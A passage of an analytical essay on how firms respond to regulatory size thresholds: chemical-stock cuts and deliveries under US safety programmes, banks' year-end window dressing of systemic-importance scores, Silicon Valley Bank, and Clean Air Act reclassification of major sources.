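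Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that until then inspectors were due to visit high-risk sites every two years and had found faults such as unmonitored intrusion alarms and missing background checks. The programme had also been checking about 500,000 workers and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot search themselves. Over the life of the programme, those checks identified 13 people on the list. Officials had not assessed how the lapse affected security overall, and the programme's old data were no longer usable when GAO asked for them. It would now be hard to use those records to count the sites that left the programme by cutting their stocks.

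The lapse removed safeguards from about 3,200 sites at once, regardless of what they stored, and ended the programme's incentive to keep stocks low. An owner who had reduced a chemical only to avoid the security standards can now restore the old stock without triggering them, while one who had redesigned the process to do without the chemical has no reason to bring it back.

### Smaller tanks and more deliveries

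A plant that uses the same amount of a chemical but keeps less in stock needs more deliveries. The Risk Management Program does not cover transport, including storage incidental to it, though other rules on carrying dangerous goods apply on the road. A lorry counts as part of the site while it is connected to the plant's equipment for loading or unloading, so a plant with a small tank must still take account of a large tanker unloading into it. A lorry delivering cylinders is never connected, so this rule does not make it part of the site.

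Whether the extra deliveries cancel the gain depends on the size of the loads. Suppose a works uses U pounds of chlorine a year and its tank holds Q pounds, which is also the size of a delivery. The tank has a chance a of failing in a year, and each delivery has a chance b of an accident that releases the whole load. There are U/Q deliveries, so the expected release is

aQ + b × (U/Q) × Q = aQ + bU

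pounds a year. Q cancels out of the second term. Halving the tank halves the expected release from storage and leaves the release from deliveries where it was, because twice as many lorries each carry half as much. If the lorries do not shrink with the tank, the deliveries become more dangerous. The table shows both cases for a works that uses 48,000 pounds a year, with invented chances of 1 in 10,000 for the tank and 1 in 100,000 for a delivery.

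| Tank | Deliveries a year | Load on each lorry | Expected release from tank | Expected release from deliveries | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 pounds | 10 | 4,800 pounds | 0.48 pounds | 0.48 pounds | 0.96 pounds |
| 2,400 pounds | 20 | 2,400 pounds | 0.24 pounds | 0.48 pounds | 0.72 pounds |
| 2,400 pounds | 20 | 4,800 pounds | 0.24 pounds | 0.96 pounds | 1.20 pounds |

In the bottom row, the supplier still sends full lorries, but each leaves half its load at the works and takes the rest to another customer. The total rises by a quarter, even though the works has halved its tank and left the programme. With full lorries, the smaller tank would lower the total only if the large tank were more than 20 times as likely to fail in a year as a single delivery was to go wrong. The real ratio depends on the chemical, the route and the equipment, so a regulator would have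 to estimate it for each trade.

This result could change because harm does not rise in exact proportion to the pounds spilled. If it rises more slowly, as it may for a cloud over evenly spread houses, two small spills do more damage than one large spill of the same total size, and the extra deliveries add more risk than the table shows. Each trip also carries the risk of an ordinary road crash, which depends little on the load. However, a spill on an empty road may reach fewer people than a leak from a tank in the middle of a town. Deliveries also add work at the site. When owners choose a more likely accident to analyse alongside the worst case, eCFR tells them to consider split or uncoupled transfer hoses and mishandled shipping containers, and both happen more often with more deliveries.

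A plant can avoid the trade-off by needing less of the chemical or by making it where it is used. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* applies Kletz's idea to transport as well as storage and mentions plants that make phosgene on site instead of shipping and storing it in bulk. Kletz gives the example of a malaria insecticide so potent that a few boxes replace a truckload of DDT. Inspectors can therefore learn a good deal by comparing a plant's yearly purchases with its stock. If both have halved, the hazard has probably fallen on the road as well as at the plant, but if only the stock has halved, the plant has just switched to more frequent deliveries.

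### Other sites and unlisted substances

An owner can also move part of the stock elsewhere. The programme treats buildings as one site if they belong to the same industrial group, stand on adjoining land and have the same owner or operator. A railway line between two properties does not by itself make them adjoining. Like the owner who split solvent between two yards, a works with 4,800 pounds of chlorine could leave the programme by moving half of it to a yard two miles away, without reducing its total stock. The programme also exempts ammonia that farmers hold for use as fertiliser, so a dealer who delivers it earlier in the season moves it from a tank the programme covers to exempt tanks on farms.

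The rule handles the problem better within a single site. Splitting one tank into two gets an owner below the threshold only if the tanks are unconnected and far enough apart that one accident could not involve both. An owner who meets that condition has also made the worst possible accident smaller.

The exemptions for weaker mixtures are less reliable. EPA lists hydrochloric acid at concentrations of 37 per cent or more, with a threshold of 15,000 pounds, so 36 per cent acid is exempt from the programme. EPA puts the danger distance for a spilled drum at a rural site at 0.4 miles for 37 per cent acid and 0.3 miles for 36 per cent. In town it is 0.2 miles for both. A warehouse with a truckload of 78 drums, over 41,000 pounds, could leave the programme by ordering the slightly weaker acid, but its worst spill would evaporate only about 16 per cent more slowly. Diluting a chemical further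 does more good. If a plant replaces pure ammonia with a solution below 20 per cent, which is also unlisted, most of what leaks is water, and the ammonia has to evaporate from a pool before it can drift away. Kletz would have counted that as keeping a material in a less hazardous form.

An owner can also switch to a dangerous substance that is not on the list. On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, set off a stock of ammonium nitrate, and the explosion killed 15 people. The company had filed a plan for anhydrous (water-free) ammonia, which the programme covers, but ammonium nitrate was not on the list then or in June 2026. EPA's criteria for listing substances cover poisonous gases and vapours and flammable gases and liquids, but not explosive solids. The danger was well known, since a terrorist had used ammonium nitrate mixed with fuel oil to kill 168 people in Oklahoma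 City in 1995. The Department of Homeland Security proposed a security programme for the chemical in 2011, but it was still not in force in July 2015, according to GAO.

West shows a gap in the list, but nothing suggests that the company chose ammonium nitrate to avoid a rule. Because both chemicals are nitrogen fertilisers, however, a dealer could replace all the ammonia with ammonium nitrate, cut the listed stock to zero and deregister. This would look like a success on the register, although the town would now face a possible explosion instead of a possible gas cloud. An inspector would see the new danger only by checking everything on the premises, not just the listed chemical.

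### The duty to look for safer technology

A 2024 EPA rule requires owners to carry out a "safer technology and alternatives analysis" by 10 May 2027. The rule defines inherently safer technology much as Kletz did, as using less of a regulated substance, replacing it with something less hazardous, handling it under milder conditions or simplifying the process. It also says that judging whether a change is practicable includes considering "potential transferred risks", which would give an owner who wants a smaller tank reason to examine the extra deliveries. A switch from ammonia to ammonium nitrate would look much worse in that analysis than it does in a register.

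The duty may not last until its deadline because EPA has proposed removing it, though the version of the rule in force on 4 June 2026 still contained it. According to EPA, it adopted new requirements in 2017 to strengthen the programme, but most of them never took effect, and it withdrew or changed some of them in 2019.

Even if the duty survives, it is one of the prevention requirements for Program 3, the programme's most demanding tier, and no part of the programme applies to a process below its threshold. An owner who has already cut the stock to just under the threshold would therefore not have to consider whether a smaller stock shifts the danger onto the road, though an owner who stays in the programme would.

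## Banks that shrink, and banks that shrink for the reporting date

One of the main international banking rules relies mostly on figures for a bank's size on a single day, whereas an inspector can check a chemical tank on any day of the year. Banks can therefore reduce those figures for that day alone, and economists have observed them doing so in confidential supervisory data.

### Why regulators look at size

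Ratnovski's *Bank Size and Systemic Risk* gives three reasons why the failure of a large bank does more damage than that of a small one. A large bank's failure drains cash from the rest of the banking system, small banks cannot easily take over work that depends on scale, and each extra dollar of taxpayer support may cost more as the total grows. The last reason also implies that harm grows faster than size.

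Lorenc and Zhang (2018) compared stress at US banks of different sizes with economic growth in *The Differential Impact of Bank Size on Systemic Risk*, a Federal Reserve working paper. According to Central Banking's *Researchers explore impact of bank stress on the real economy*, they counted a bank as under stress if it failed or received help from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US deposits. Stress among the largest 1 per cent of banks lowered growth. The effect was more than twice as large for the top 0.15 per cent as for the top 0.75 per cent, and more than three times as large as for the top 1 per cent.

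So harm rises with size, but these ratios alone do not show whether a country is safer with three banks of $100 billion than with one of $300 billion. If the banks in the top 0.15 per cent are, on average, three times as big as those in the top 1 per cent, a threefold effect is only proportional to size, and three smaller failures would do as much harm as one large one. If harm rises with the square of size, each $100 billion failure does a ninth of the damage of a $300 billion failure, and the three together do a third.

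That sum also assumes that the three banks fail separately. Kress and Turk (2020) argue in *Too Many to Fail* that banking crises have historically most often involved many small institutions failing at the same time. Three banks split from one would probably hold similar loans, so one recession could cause all three to fail. Varotto and Zhao (2018) found in *Systemic risk and bank size* that the usual indicators of systemic risk (the danger that trouble at one bank spreads to the whole system) mostly follow size, but that smaller banks can still be a considerable threat. Central Banking's *Boston Fed paper looks at wider impact of banking stress* reports that milder, non-systemic episodes also bring a sizeable and lasting contraction, though a smaller one than systemic crises do.

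A smaller bank therefore usually poses less risk, though this is more certain among the very largest banks than among mid-sized ones. Shrinking reduces the risk only if the bank is still smaller when it fails.

### From year-end figures to a capital surcharge

Each year the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards for banks, identifies the *global systemically important banks*, those whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. These banks must hold extra *capital*, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The Cleveland Fed's *Sizing Up Systemic Risk* (2017) lists the five sources of damage that the committee tries to measure: size, ties to other financial firms, services that would be hard to replace, cross-border business and complexity.

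Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, describe the arithmetic. Each of the five categories carries a weight of 20 per cent, divided among 13 indicators in all. For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of about 75 of the world's largest banks. The systemic-importance score is the weighted average of these shares:

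score = sum of (weight × bank's share of the sample total) × 10,000

Scores are in basis points, or hundredths of a per cent, so a bank with 2 per cent of everything measured would score 200. The surcharge rises in steps and is a percentage of *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The last column shows the extra capital for a bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets.

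| Score | Surcharge | Extra capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 130 | None | None |
| 130 to 229 | 1.0% | €10 billion |
| 230 to 329 | 1.5% | €15 billion |
| 330 to 429 | 2.0% | €20 billion |
| 430 to 529 | 2.5% | €25 billion |
| 530 to 629 | 3.5% | €35 billion |

Each step is a notch. One more point, from 229 to 230, costs this bank €5 billion of capital.

Avoiding that point may not take much. Suppose the bank expects a score of 234 and holds 6 per cent of the sample's over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts, such as swaps of fixed for floating interest, that two parties agree directly instead of on an exchange. The indicator is their *notional amount*, the face value used to calculate the payments, and its weight is 6.67 per cent. Derivatives therefore contribute 600 × 0.0667 = 40 points to the score. If the bank cuts its derivatives book by a fifth for the last day of the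 year, its score drops by about 8 points to 226, and it saves the €5 billion.

Most of a bank's score depends on the last day of its financial year. *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) examined a version of the method in which 10 of the 12 indicators, with nearly 87 per cent of the weight, were measured only on that day. The other two, including the volume of payments, added up activity over the whole year.

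### Cuts that last

The surcharge is meant to make banks hold more capital and to discourage them from becoming more dangerous. A bank that permanently sells its derivatives business has a lower score in March and September as well as in December, and its failure would disrupt fewer counterparties.

There is some evidence that capital surcharges lead less profitable banks to shrink. Goel, Lewrick and Mathur (2021), in *Does regulation only bite the less profitable?*, compared banks subject to the framework for global systemically important banks with similar banks outside it. The less profitable banks in the framework reduced their systemic footprint relative to similarly unprofitable peers, while the more profitable ones kept growing at the same pace as theirs. A surcharge therefore shrinks the banks that gain little from being large, which are not necessarily the riskiest.

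Official scores are a poor way to check whether such a cut lasted, because they are based on year-end figures. They also measure market share, so the scores of all the banks in the sample always add up to 10,000. The total stays the same when one bank sells a business to another, and no score changes if every bank doubles its derivatives. A falling score shows that a bank's share of the sample's activity fell on the reporting date. The danger to the system falls with it only if the business ended or went to banks whose failure would do less harm.

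### Cuts that last for days

*Window dressing* means lowering the metric only around the date it is measured. Garcia and colleagues cite complaints about the practice at American banks in the years after the Civil War. They asked whether it was now large enough to change which banks face a surcharge.

The official score is calculated only once a year, so researchers estimated it for the other quarters. They matched items in the regular supervisory reports of 166 European Union banks, from the end of 2014 to early 2020, to the ten snapshot indicators. They assumed that the sample totals changed at a steady rate between year-ends. The estimated scores of systemically important banks fell at each year-end and then rose again. The average fall was nearly 20 points, compared with about 5 points for the ordinary banks in the data. At some systemically important banks it was more than 70 points,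 which is most of the width of a 100-point band.

Garcia and colleagues compared banks' reported year-end scores with estimates for the quarters on either side and concluded that up to 13 banks would have faced stricter requirements in at least one year. Three would have joined the list of systemically important banks, and the other ten would have moved up a band. Six fell into a lower band at every year-end from 2015 to 2019 and moved back up in the following quarter. Together the 13 avoided more than €31 billion of capital requirements, about 0.6 per cent of their risk-weighted assets.

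The weak point is the assumption that the totals follow a straight line between Decembers. If banks outside the EU also shrink in December, the true totals for the other quarters are higher than the line implies, and the European scores for those quarters are too high. Garcia and colleagues tried an extreme case in which the totals fall by 15 per cent every December, and 11 banks still changed band. When they estimated the December scores as well, instead of using the reported ones, the number fell to 9 in the main version and 5 in the extreme one. On the other hand, comparing one quarter-end with another understates the December dip, because banks trim their books at every quarter-end.

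A dip in December may not be the bank's own doing. Customers may wind down their positions before the holidays, and bank levies and contributions to rescue funds also depend on year-end figures. Garcia and colleagues found that systemically important banks with thin capital cut their scores by 22 to 37 points more than the others, which looks deliberate. But thin capital gives a bank several reasons to look smaller besides the surcharge.

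### Separating the rule from the season

Naylor and colleagues, writing for the Basel Committee, had better data for isolating the effect of the surcharge. They used confidential quarterly figures for 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to mid-2022. These banks held €618 trillion of over-the-counter derivatives by notional amount in mid-2022, about 97 per cent of the world total. The figures begin before the surcharge took effect in 2016, so each bank's behaviour can be compared before and after.

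They reason that levies and holidays affect every bank, but the surcharge rewards a December cut mainly at banks close to a line between two bands. A bank in the middle of a band gains nothing by losing eight points. They therefore separate the 15 banks that were usually within 40 points below a line from the other 55. A *difference-in-differences* design then compares how much each group changed after 2016, which removes the effect of anything that altered both groups equally.

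Before 2016 both groups cut their derivatives by about 5 per cent at year-end. Afterwards the 55 carried on as before, while the cut among the 15 rose to more than 20 per cent in 2019 and was still nearly 15 per cent in 2021. After allowing for size, type of business, capital, country and whether the global surcharge or a national one was the binding requirement, Naylor and colleagues estimated the extra cut at 8 percentage points. The 15 banks held €351 trillion, and 8 per cent of that is about €28 trillion, which the paper rounds to €30 trillion, or about 5 per cent of all such derivatives in the world.

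The paper attributes around half of the year-end contraction in derivatives to the framework, but that share is best taken as rough. The average cut across all 70 banks since 2016 was 9 per cent. Applied evenly to their €618 trillion in derivatives, that would be about €56 trillion, half of which is €28 trillion. But the cuts were uneven, and the paper estimates that the 15 banks alone cut some €70 trillion in 2019.

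The other 55 banks did not take up the business that the 15 had dropped. If they had, their own December dips would have become shallower after 2016, which did not happen. The contracts disappeared from the market for a few days or weeks and then came back.

There is a puzzle in how the paper measures the cut. With Q3 and Q4 for the amounts at the end of the third and fourth quarters, and Q1 for the first quarter of the next year, its formula is

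cut = [(Q3 − Q4) + (Q1 − Q4)] / [½ × (Q3 + Q1)] × 100

A bank with 100 at the end of September, 91 in December and 100 again in March has cut its book by 9 per cent. The formula gives 18, because it adds December's shortfall against September to its shortfall against March and divides by a single average. The paper treats its results as ordinary percentage falls, so if the calculations followed the formula as printed, the €30 trillion should be nearer €15 trillion. Three checks in the paper's appendix make that less likely. They count the fall only once and still put the extra cut at 6, 6 and 8 percentage points, which on €351 trillion is between €21 trillion and €28 trillion.

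How one defines "close to a line" matters more. Naylor and colleagues repeated the comparison with five definitions.

| Scores counted as close to a line | Extra year-end cut after 2016 | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 40 below to the line | 8 points | Yes |
| From 30 below to the line | 12 points | Yes |
| From 25 below to 5 above | 8 points | Yes |
| From 25 below to 25 above | 4 points | No |
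| From 20 below to 15 above | 0 points | No |

The effect fades as the group includes more banks above the line. Naylor and colleagues' explanation is that a bank just above a line may not bother to dip under it because it expects supervisors to move it back up. Supervisors can use their judgement to move a bank up a band, and they do so more readily than they move one down. This explanation is plausible, but Naylor and colleagues chose their main definition of the group after looking at a plot of the same data, which makes a result that depends on that definition less secure.

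The grouping has a second weakness. A bank that cuts hard every December may be in the "just below" group partly because of those cuts. The group may therefore include the banks that window-dress most, which would make the estimate too high for a typical bank just below a line. Naylor and colleagues point to an error that would make the estimate too low. Membership was fixed for the whole period, but the number of banks actually just below a line fell from 16 in 2017 to 7 in 2021, so in later years some of the 15 had nothing to gain from cutting. That could be why the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant in 2020 and 2021.

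The results for *repos* are weaker. In a repo, a bank borrows cash for a short time, often overnight, against securities it promises to buy back. The extra year-end cut was 13 points but only marginally significant. Quarterly data are poorly suited to studying repos, since a bank can drop them at a few days' notice. According to Naylor and colleagues, a study of daily transactions at only six banks found that, in the last four days of the year, systemically important banks close to a threshold cut the repos that appear on their balance sheets but kept up those that do not.

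These weaknesses give little reason to doubt that the surcharge causes window dressing, since both the timing and the position of the banks that do it fit that explanation. The size of the effect is much less certain.

### What a December cut does to the hazard

A bank can fail on any day of the year, as Lehman Brothers did on 15 September 2008. Suppose the bank in the earlier example has a score of 234 for 355 days and 226 for the last ten. Its average score over the year is 233.8, so if a crisis is equally likely on every day, the expected harm from its failure has fallen by about a tenth of 1 per cent. But the surcharge based on the year-end score applies for a full year, and throughout that year the bank has €5 billion less capital than the rule intends for a bank of its importance. The risk has gone up, because the bank has less capital to absorb losses and its failure would do almost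 as much harm.

Even in those ten days the bank may be little safer. If it owes payments on a €1 billion swap and receives the same payments on another, cancelling both removes €2 billion of notional amount and the risk that either counterparty defaults, but leaves the bank's exposure to interest rates unchanged.

Each bank that shrinks in December also raises the scores of banks that do not, because scores are shares of a total. Garcia and colleagues note that this may hurt banks that lend mainly to households and companies, since they cannot wind down a mortgage book for a week as a trading bank can wind down interbank loans. Clients who need to trade in late December find fewer banks willing to deal, and a shock then would hit a thinner market. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed scoring banks on averages over the year instead of year-end values.

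### Assets that left while the risk stayed

Averaging would catch a bank that shrinks for a week, but not one that keeps assets off its balance sheet all year while remaining liable for them. Before 2008, many large banks did this through *conduits*, shell companies they set up to buy loans and securities. A conduit paid for these assets by selling short-term debt, called asset-backed commercial paper, to investors such as money-market funds, and it had to sell new paper every few weeks to repay the old. Investors bought the paper because the bank guaranteed repayment.

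Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez studied these arrangements in *Securitization without risk transfer* (2013). Banks had moved $1.3 trillion of assets into conduits and worded the guarantees to reduce the capital that regulators required. The rules required far less capital for a promise to lend to the conduit if it ran short of cash (a liquidity guarantee) than for a promise to cover its losses, although in practice the two protected investors in much the same way. In the United States, from 2004, a short-term liquidity guarantee needed about a tenth of the capital that the assets themselves would have needed. On $10 billion of ordinary loans, the requirement fell from $800 million to about $80 million.

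In August 2007, investors who feared that the assets included bad mortgages stopped renewing the commercial paper. The banks had to honour their guarantees, and Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez found that the banks, not the outside investors, bore most of the losses. Banks with less capital had been keener to use the lenient guarantees, so the risk was concentrated in the banks least able to absorb it.

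The balance sheets were correct under the accounting rules of the time, and they showed smaller banks on every day of the year. Supervisors needed to know who would bear the losses if the assets fell in value. If the bank would still bear them after selling the assets, the sale has changed little besides its reported size. The systemic-importance score partly allows for this because its main size indicator is total exposure as defined for the Basel leverage ratio, which includes guarantees and other commitments as well as assets.

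### Silicon Valley Bank

A bank's reported size can also be accurate and steady all year while the risk comes from something else. When the Federal Reserve proposed new categories for large banks in 2018, it said the failure of a bank with $100 billion to $250 billion of assets was unlikely to affect US financial stability, though it could hurt growth and jobs more than the failure of a smaller bank, according to a summary by the law firm Venable (2019). Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion of assets at the end of 2022. It failed on 10 March 2023, and within two days the government had promised to protect all its depositors, including those with uninsured deposits, to stop the trouble from spreading.

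The bank took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors. Federal insurance covers $250,000 per depositor, and these customers kept millions in their accounts, so around nine-tenths of the bank's deposits were uninsured. Insured depositors have little reason to run, but uninsured depositors who hear a bad rumour have a strong reason to withdraw their money before checking whether it is true.

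The bank had put much of this money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. Such bonds are safe in the sense that the borrower will repay, but their price falls when rates rise. Take a bond that pays $1.50 a year for ten years and then returns $100. Once new bonds pay 4 per cent, a buyer will give only about $80 for it:

1.50 × 8.11 + 100 / 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 12.2 + 67.6 = 79.8

A bank can hold a ten-year bond that is worth $80 today until it repays $100, but has to sell at $80 if its depositors want their cash now. By the end of 2022, the bonds that Silicon Valley Bank planned to hold to maturity had lost about $15 billion in value, almost as much as its equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let the bank leave this loss out of its equity as long as it did not sell the bonds. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on the sale of other bonds, and the next day customers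 withdrew $42 billion.

The bank could have survived either weakness alone. With insured depositors, it could have waited for its bonds to mature, and with short-term bonds, it could have paid everyone who asked. In terms of h(M, A), the metric M was $210 billion, and both causes that mattered were among the other inputs, A. A bank with the same total assets but insured depositors and floating-rate loans would have been far less likely to suffer a run, yet a size threshold would treat the two banks alike.

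Shrinking would not necessarily have helped either. Had the bank sold $20 billion of its shortest-term and safest assets to repay some of its steadiest lenders, it would have been a tenth smaller but less able to meet a run, because bonds it could sell only at a loss would have made up more of its remaining assets. A supervisor who sees a bank's assets fall needs to know which assets went, and which depositors or lenders went with them. Size was still of some use as a warning, because the bank's assets had roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, and growth that fast is a reason to look at where the money comes from and what the bank does with it.

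The Federal Reserve has since become less sure how large a bank must be before its troubles harm the banking system. Its *Examining the Sensitivity of Regional Banks to Macroeconomic Shocks* (2026) concludes from the 2023 episode that trouble at regional banks, which it defines as those with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets, may also cause wider stress. Even the largest of these are less than half the size of Silicon Valley Bank. Elkamhi and Yang's *Too Big to Fail, Too Small to Survive* (2026) reports that the deposits withdrawn from Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic went overwhelmingly to the four largest national banks, making them even larger.

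## The safeguards a firm escapes by staying below the line

A firm that makes a real and lasting cut to stay below a threshold, unlike a bank that shrinks only for the last days of December, can still end up more dangerous than it would have been under the rule. This happens when the safeguards it avoids would have lowered the risk by more than the cut did.

Suppose a plant has one tank holding 12,000 pounds of a flammable gas, and the chemical programme's threshold for that gas is 10,000 pounds. The owner cuts the stock to 9,900 pounds and deregisters, which ends the programme's prevention duties. If the hazard is proportional to the stock, it has fallen by 17.5 per cent. If the programme would have cut the risk by 30 per cent, the neighbours would have been safer had the plant kept the larger stock and stayed in the programme.

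### The break-even cut

Let M₀ be the stock that a plant would hold if it were regulated, M₁ the stock that it holds to stay below the threshold, and s the share of the risk that the rule's safeguards remove. The risk at the regulated plant is (1 − s) × h(M₀), and at the unregulated one it is h(M₁). Staying below the line is the safer choice only when

h(M₁) < (1 − s) × h(M₀)

When hazard is proportional to the metric, the percentage cut in the metric must exceed s. The table shows the calculation for the plant above, counting each pound of unguarded stock as one unit of risk.

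| Share of risk the programme removes | Risk of 12,000 pounds inside the programme | Risk of 9,900 pounds outside it | Stock above which a drop to 9,900 pounds is safer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10,800 | 9,900 | 11,000 pounds |
| 17.5% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 12,000 pounds |
| 30% | 8,400 | 9,900 | 14,143 pounds |
| 50% | 6,000 | 9,900 | 19,800 pounds |

Firms that bunch just below a threshold do badly on this test because they needed only a small cut to get there. Of the 55 solvent warehouses that turned customers away to stay at 100 tonnes, the largest cut was 9.9 per cent, by a warehouse that would otherwise have held 111 tonnes. Safeguards that removed a tenth of the risk would have protected the neighbours of all 55 better. A small cut removes more risk when the hazard rises faster than the metric. The impact energy of a falling drone, for example, rises with the square of its mass,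 so a 17.5 per cent cut in mass removes 32 per cent of the energy.

M₀ can be larger than the stock the plant had before, because an owner who has paid for the programme no longer has the threshold as a reason to stay small. The regulated plant might grow to 15,000 pounds. If s is 30 per cent, its risk would then be 10,500, and the plant that stayed at 9,900 pounds would be safer.

A firm also keeps some safeguards when the law stops requiring them. A plant that leaves the chemical programme doesn't tear out its alarms, and an AI developer below a compute threshold may still run some of the tests that it would owe above it. If v is the share of the risk that the remaining safeguards remove, the condition becomes

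(1 − v) × h(M₁) < (1 − s) × h(M₀)

If v equals s, any real cut is a gain. People who disagree about whether firms should be free to leave a rule are therefore often disagreeing about v, which is a fact about what firms do after they leave.

### Better than no rule, worse than the rule

The plant with 9,900 pounds can look like a success or a failure, depending on the comparison. With no rule, it would have held 12,000 pounds without safeguards, so the threshold has lowered its risk by 17.5 per cent. If it had kept the 12,000 pounds in a programme that removes 30 per cent of the risk, its risk would have equalled that of 8,400 pounds without safeguards, so leaving the programme has raised its risk by 18 per cent.

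Comparing a firm below the line with how it would operate if there were no rule shows whether the threshold has done any good. A legislator deciding whether to let firms leave, or where to put the line, needs to compare the firm with how it would operate if regulated. People who defend an exit tend to make the first comparison and its critics the second, so they can keep disagreeing even when both have their facts right.

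### Ten tons a year

Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant is a *major source* if it emits, or has the potential to emit, at least 10 tons a year of any one hazardous air pollutant or 25 tons a year of all of them combined. The list of these pollutants includes mercury, benzene and almost two hundred others. A plant below both thresholds is an *area source*.

Major sources must meet standards based on "maximum achievable control technology", meaning the largest cut in emissions that EPA judges achievable after weighing the cost. EPA's *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2024) explains that area sources usually face weaker standards, based on typical performance in their industry, and are then exempt from a second review of the remaining health risk. Some industries have no federal standard for area sources.

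Chemical safeguards make a leak less likely but don't change how much of the chemical a plant holds, whereas air pollution controls reduce the emissions on which the threshold is based. Suppose a plant with no controls would emit 40 tons of a solvent a year, and its standard requires equipment that destroys 95 per cent of it. The regulated plant emits 2 tons, far below the threshold, but only because it follows the rule for plants above the threshold. If it could become an area source and its industry had no area-source standard, it could turn the equipment down and let its emissions rise towards 10 tons. It would then emit nearly five times as much as under the rule, though still only about a quarter of what it would emit with no controls.

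### "Once in, always in"

Soon after EPA issued its first standards, companies began asking when a plant could become an area source. John Seitz, who directed EPA's air quality planning office, replied in a May 1995 memorandum that a plant could do so until the first date on which it had to comply with a major-source standard. After that, the standard applied permanently, however low the plant's emissions fell. Lawyers and regulators called this "once in, always in". EPA proposed to loosen the policy in 2003 for plants that prevent pollution at source, and to replace it in 2007, but finalised only a few provisions for a voluntary programme.

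In January 2018 EPA withdrew the policy, saying that a plain reading of the statute did not support it. EPA's *Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources Under Section 112* (2020) made the withdrawal a binding rule. Congress had defined major and area sources by tons of emissions, with no date, though it did use dates to distinguish new plants from existing ones. Under the 2020 rule a plant can therefore give up major-source status at any time, once its actual and potential emissions are below both thresholds. If it goes back over either one, the major-source rules apply again immediately.

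EPA also considered and rejected a rule that would have barred reclassified plants from raising their emissions above their old limits. It reasoned that Congress had set the thresholds at 10 and 25 tons and that an agency could not set a lower one for some plants. It also saw no logical reason to let a plant reclassify the day before its first compliance date but not the day after. The legal argument may be right, but there is a practical reason to treat the two cases differently. Before the compliance date, a plant that emits 40 tons has to make a large cut to get below 10. Afterwards it has already installed the equipment, so it can reclassify without any further cut.

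In September 2023 EPA, by then under a different administration, proposed to close that gap. A plant that reclassified would have had to keep its existing controls, follow controls written for reclassified plants in its industry, or persuade its permitting authority that other controls would hold emissions at or below the old level. EPA never finalized this proposal, and the rule it issued in September 2024 was narrower. The Act requires strict standards for the sources of 90 per cent of the emissions of seven pollutants, including mercury and dioxin, that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Under the 2024 rule, plants subject to the standards EPA had used to reach that 90 per cent had to keep meeting them even after reclassifying. Those plants could still escape their other standards by reclassifying, and all other plants could escape all of theirs.

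Congress cancelled the 2024 rule through a resolution that became law on 20 June 2025 as *Public Law 119-20*. The Senate passed it 52 to 46 and the House 216 to 212, according to the office of Senator John Curtis, the Utah Republican who introduced it. Under the Congressional Review Act, which provides for such votes, an agency cannot reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form without new legislation. EPA's *Congressional Review Act Revocation of 2024 Review of Final Rule Reclassification*, published on 2 January 2026 according to the rule-tracking site FR Tracker, removed the 2024 provisions and restored the 2020 text.

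### Sixty-nine plants that left

For its 2020 rule, EPA examined the permits of 69 plants that had reclassified since January 2018. It compared each plant's enforceable conditions with the major-source standard's requirements, which is the right baseline for judging an exit. At 68 plants, the permit still required the same controls or practices, or the plant had made changes that kept its emissions down, so v, in the terms used above, was about equal to s.

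The exception was a plant that applies coatings and had met its standard by using materials low in hazardous pollutants. After reclassifying, it asked to use a formulation that contained them. As a major source, it would have needed control equipment to do that. The change could add 18.75 tons a year of combined pollutants.

The review has three limits. It relied on permits, which record what a plant must do, and nobody measured stack emissions. The 69 plants were also the first to leave, and plants with nothing to change may find leaving easiest. Even if they had been a random sample, one case in 69 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 per cent.

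Their mix of industries also matters. Forty-five of the 69 were coating plants, and 39 of those had complied by switching to cleaner materials. A firm that has reformulated its paint has little reason to change back. Only 11 were chemical plants, which tend to rely on add-on equipment, such as scrubbers and flares, that operators can run less hard to save money. None of the 11 dropped its controls, but the sample is small.

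EPA also modelled plants that had not yet reclassified. It assumed that 1,614 of them, in 72 industrial categories and all emitting less than three-quarters of the thresholds, would do so. In 65 categories it expected no increase in emissions, because other rules would still apply or the plants could not easily reverse the changes they had made. In the other seven, 128 plants could emit more if their regulators let them turn down adjustable equipment. Their combined increase would be 919 to 956 tons a year, or about 7 tons per plant. An allowance for more coating plants like the one above raised the top of the range to 1,258 tons.

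EPA said its assumptions probably overstated the rise, and that seems right about the number of plants. Its cost estimates assumed that 2,567 plants would reclassify by 2025, but commenters on the 2024 rule said about 200 had. If those plants are typical, the increase would be less than a tenth of the modelled figure, but it could be larger if the plants with the most to gain reclassified first. The model also left out 953 of the 2,567 plants, which would lower its estimate. EPA lacked detailed data on these plants, most of which were in the categories for boilers and process heaters.

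### Eighteen plants around Houston

The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, produced a much larger estimate. For *Pruitt's New Air Toxics Loophole*, Carbonell, Zakaria and Sarang searched EPA's compliance database for the 13 counties around Houston and Galveston. They looked for plants that were subject to major-source standards but had reported emissions below both thresholds in the 2014 national inventory. They then read the plants' permits to confirm that leaving major-source status would free each one from at least one standard. Eighteen plants met these criteria, with combined emissions of 183 tons.

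They assumed that all 18 plants would reclassify and then emit the full 25 tons each, for a total of 450 tons, a rise of 146 per cent. Their lower estimate, an increase of 90 tons, assumes that each plant raises only its largest single pollutant, to 10 tons. They call both figures illustrative.

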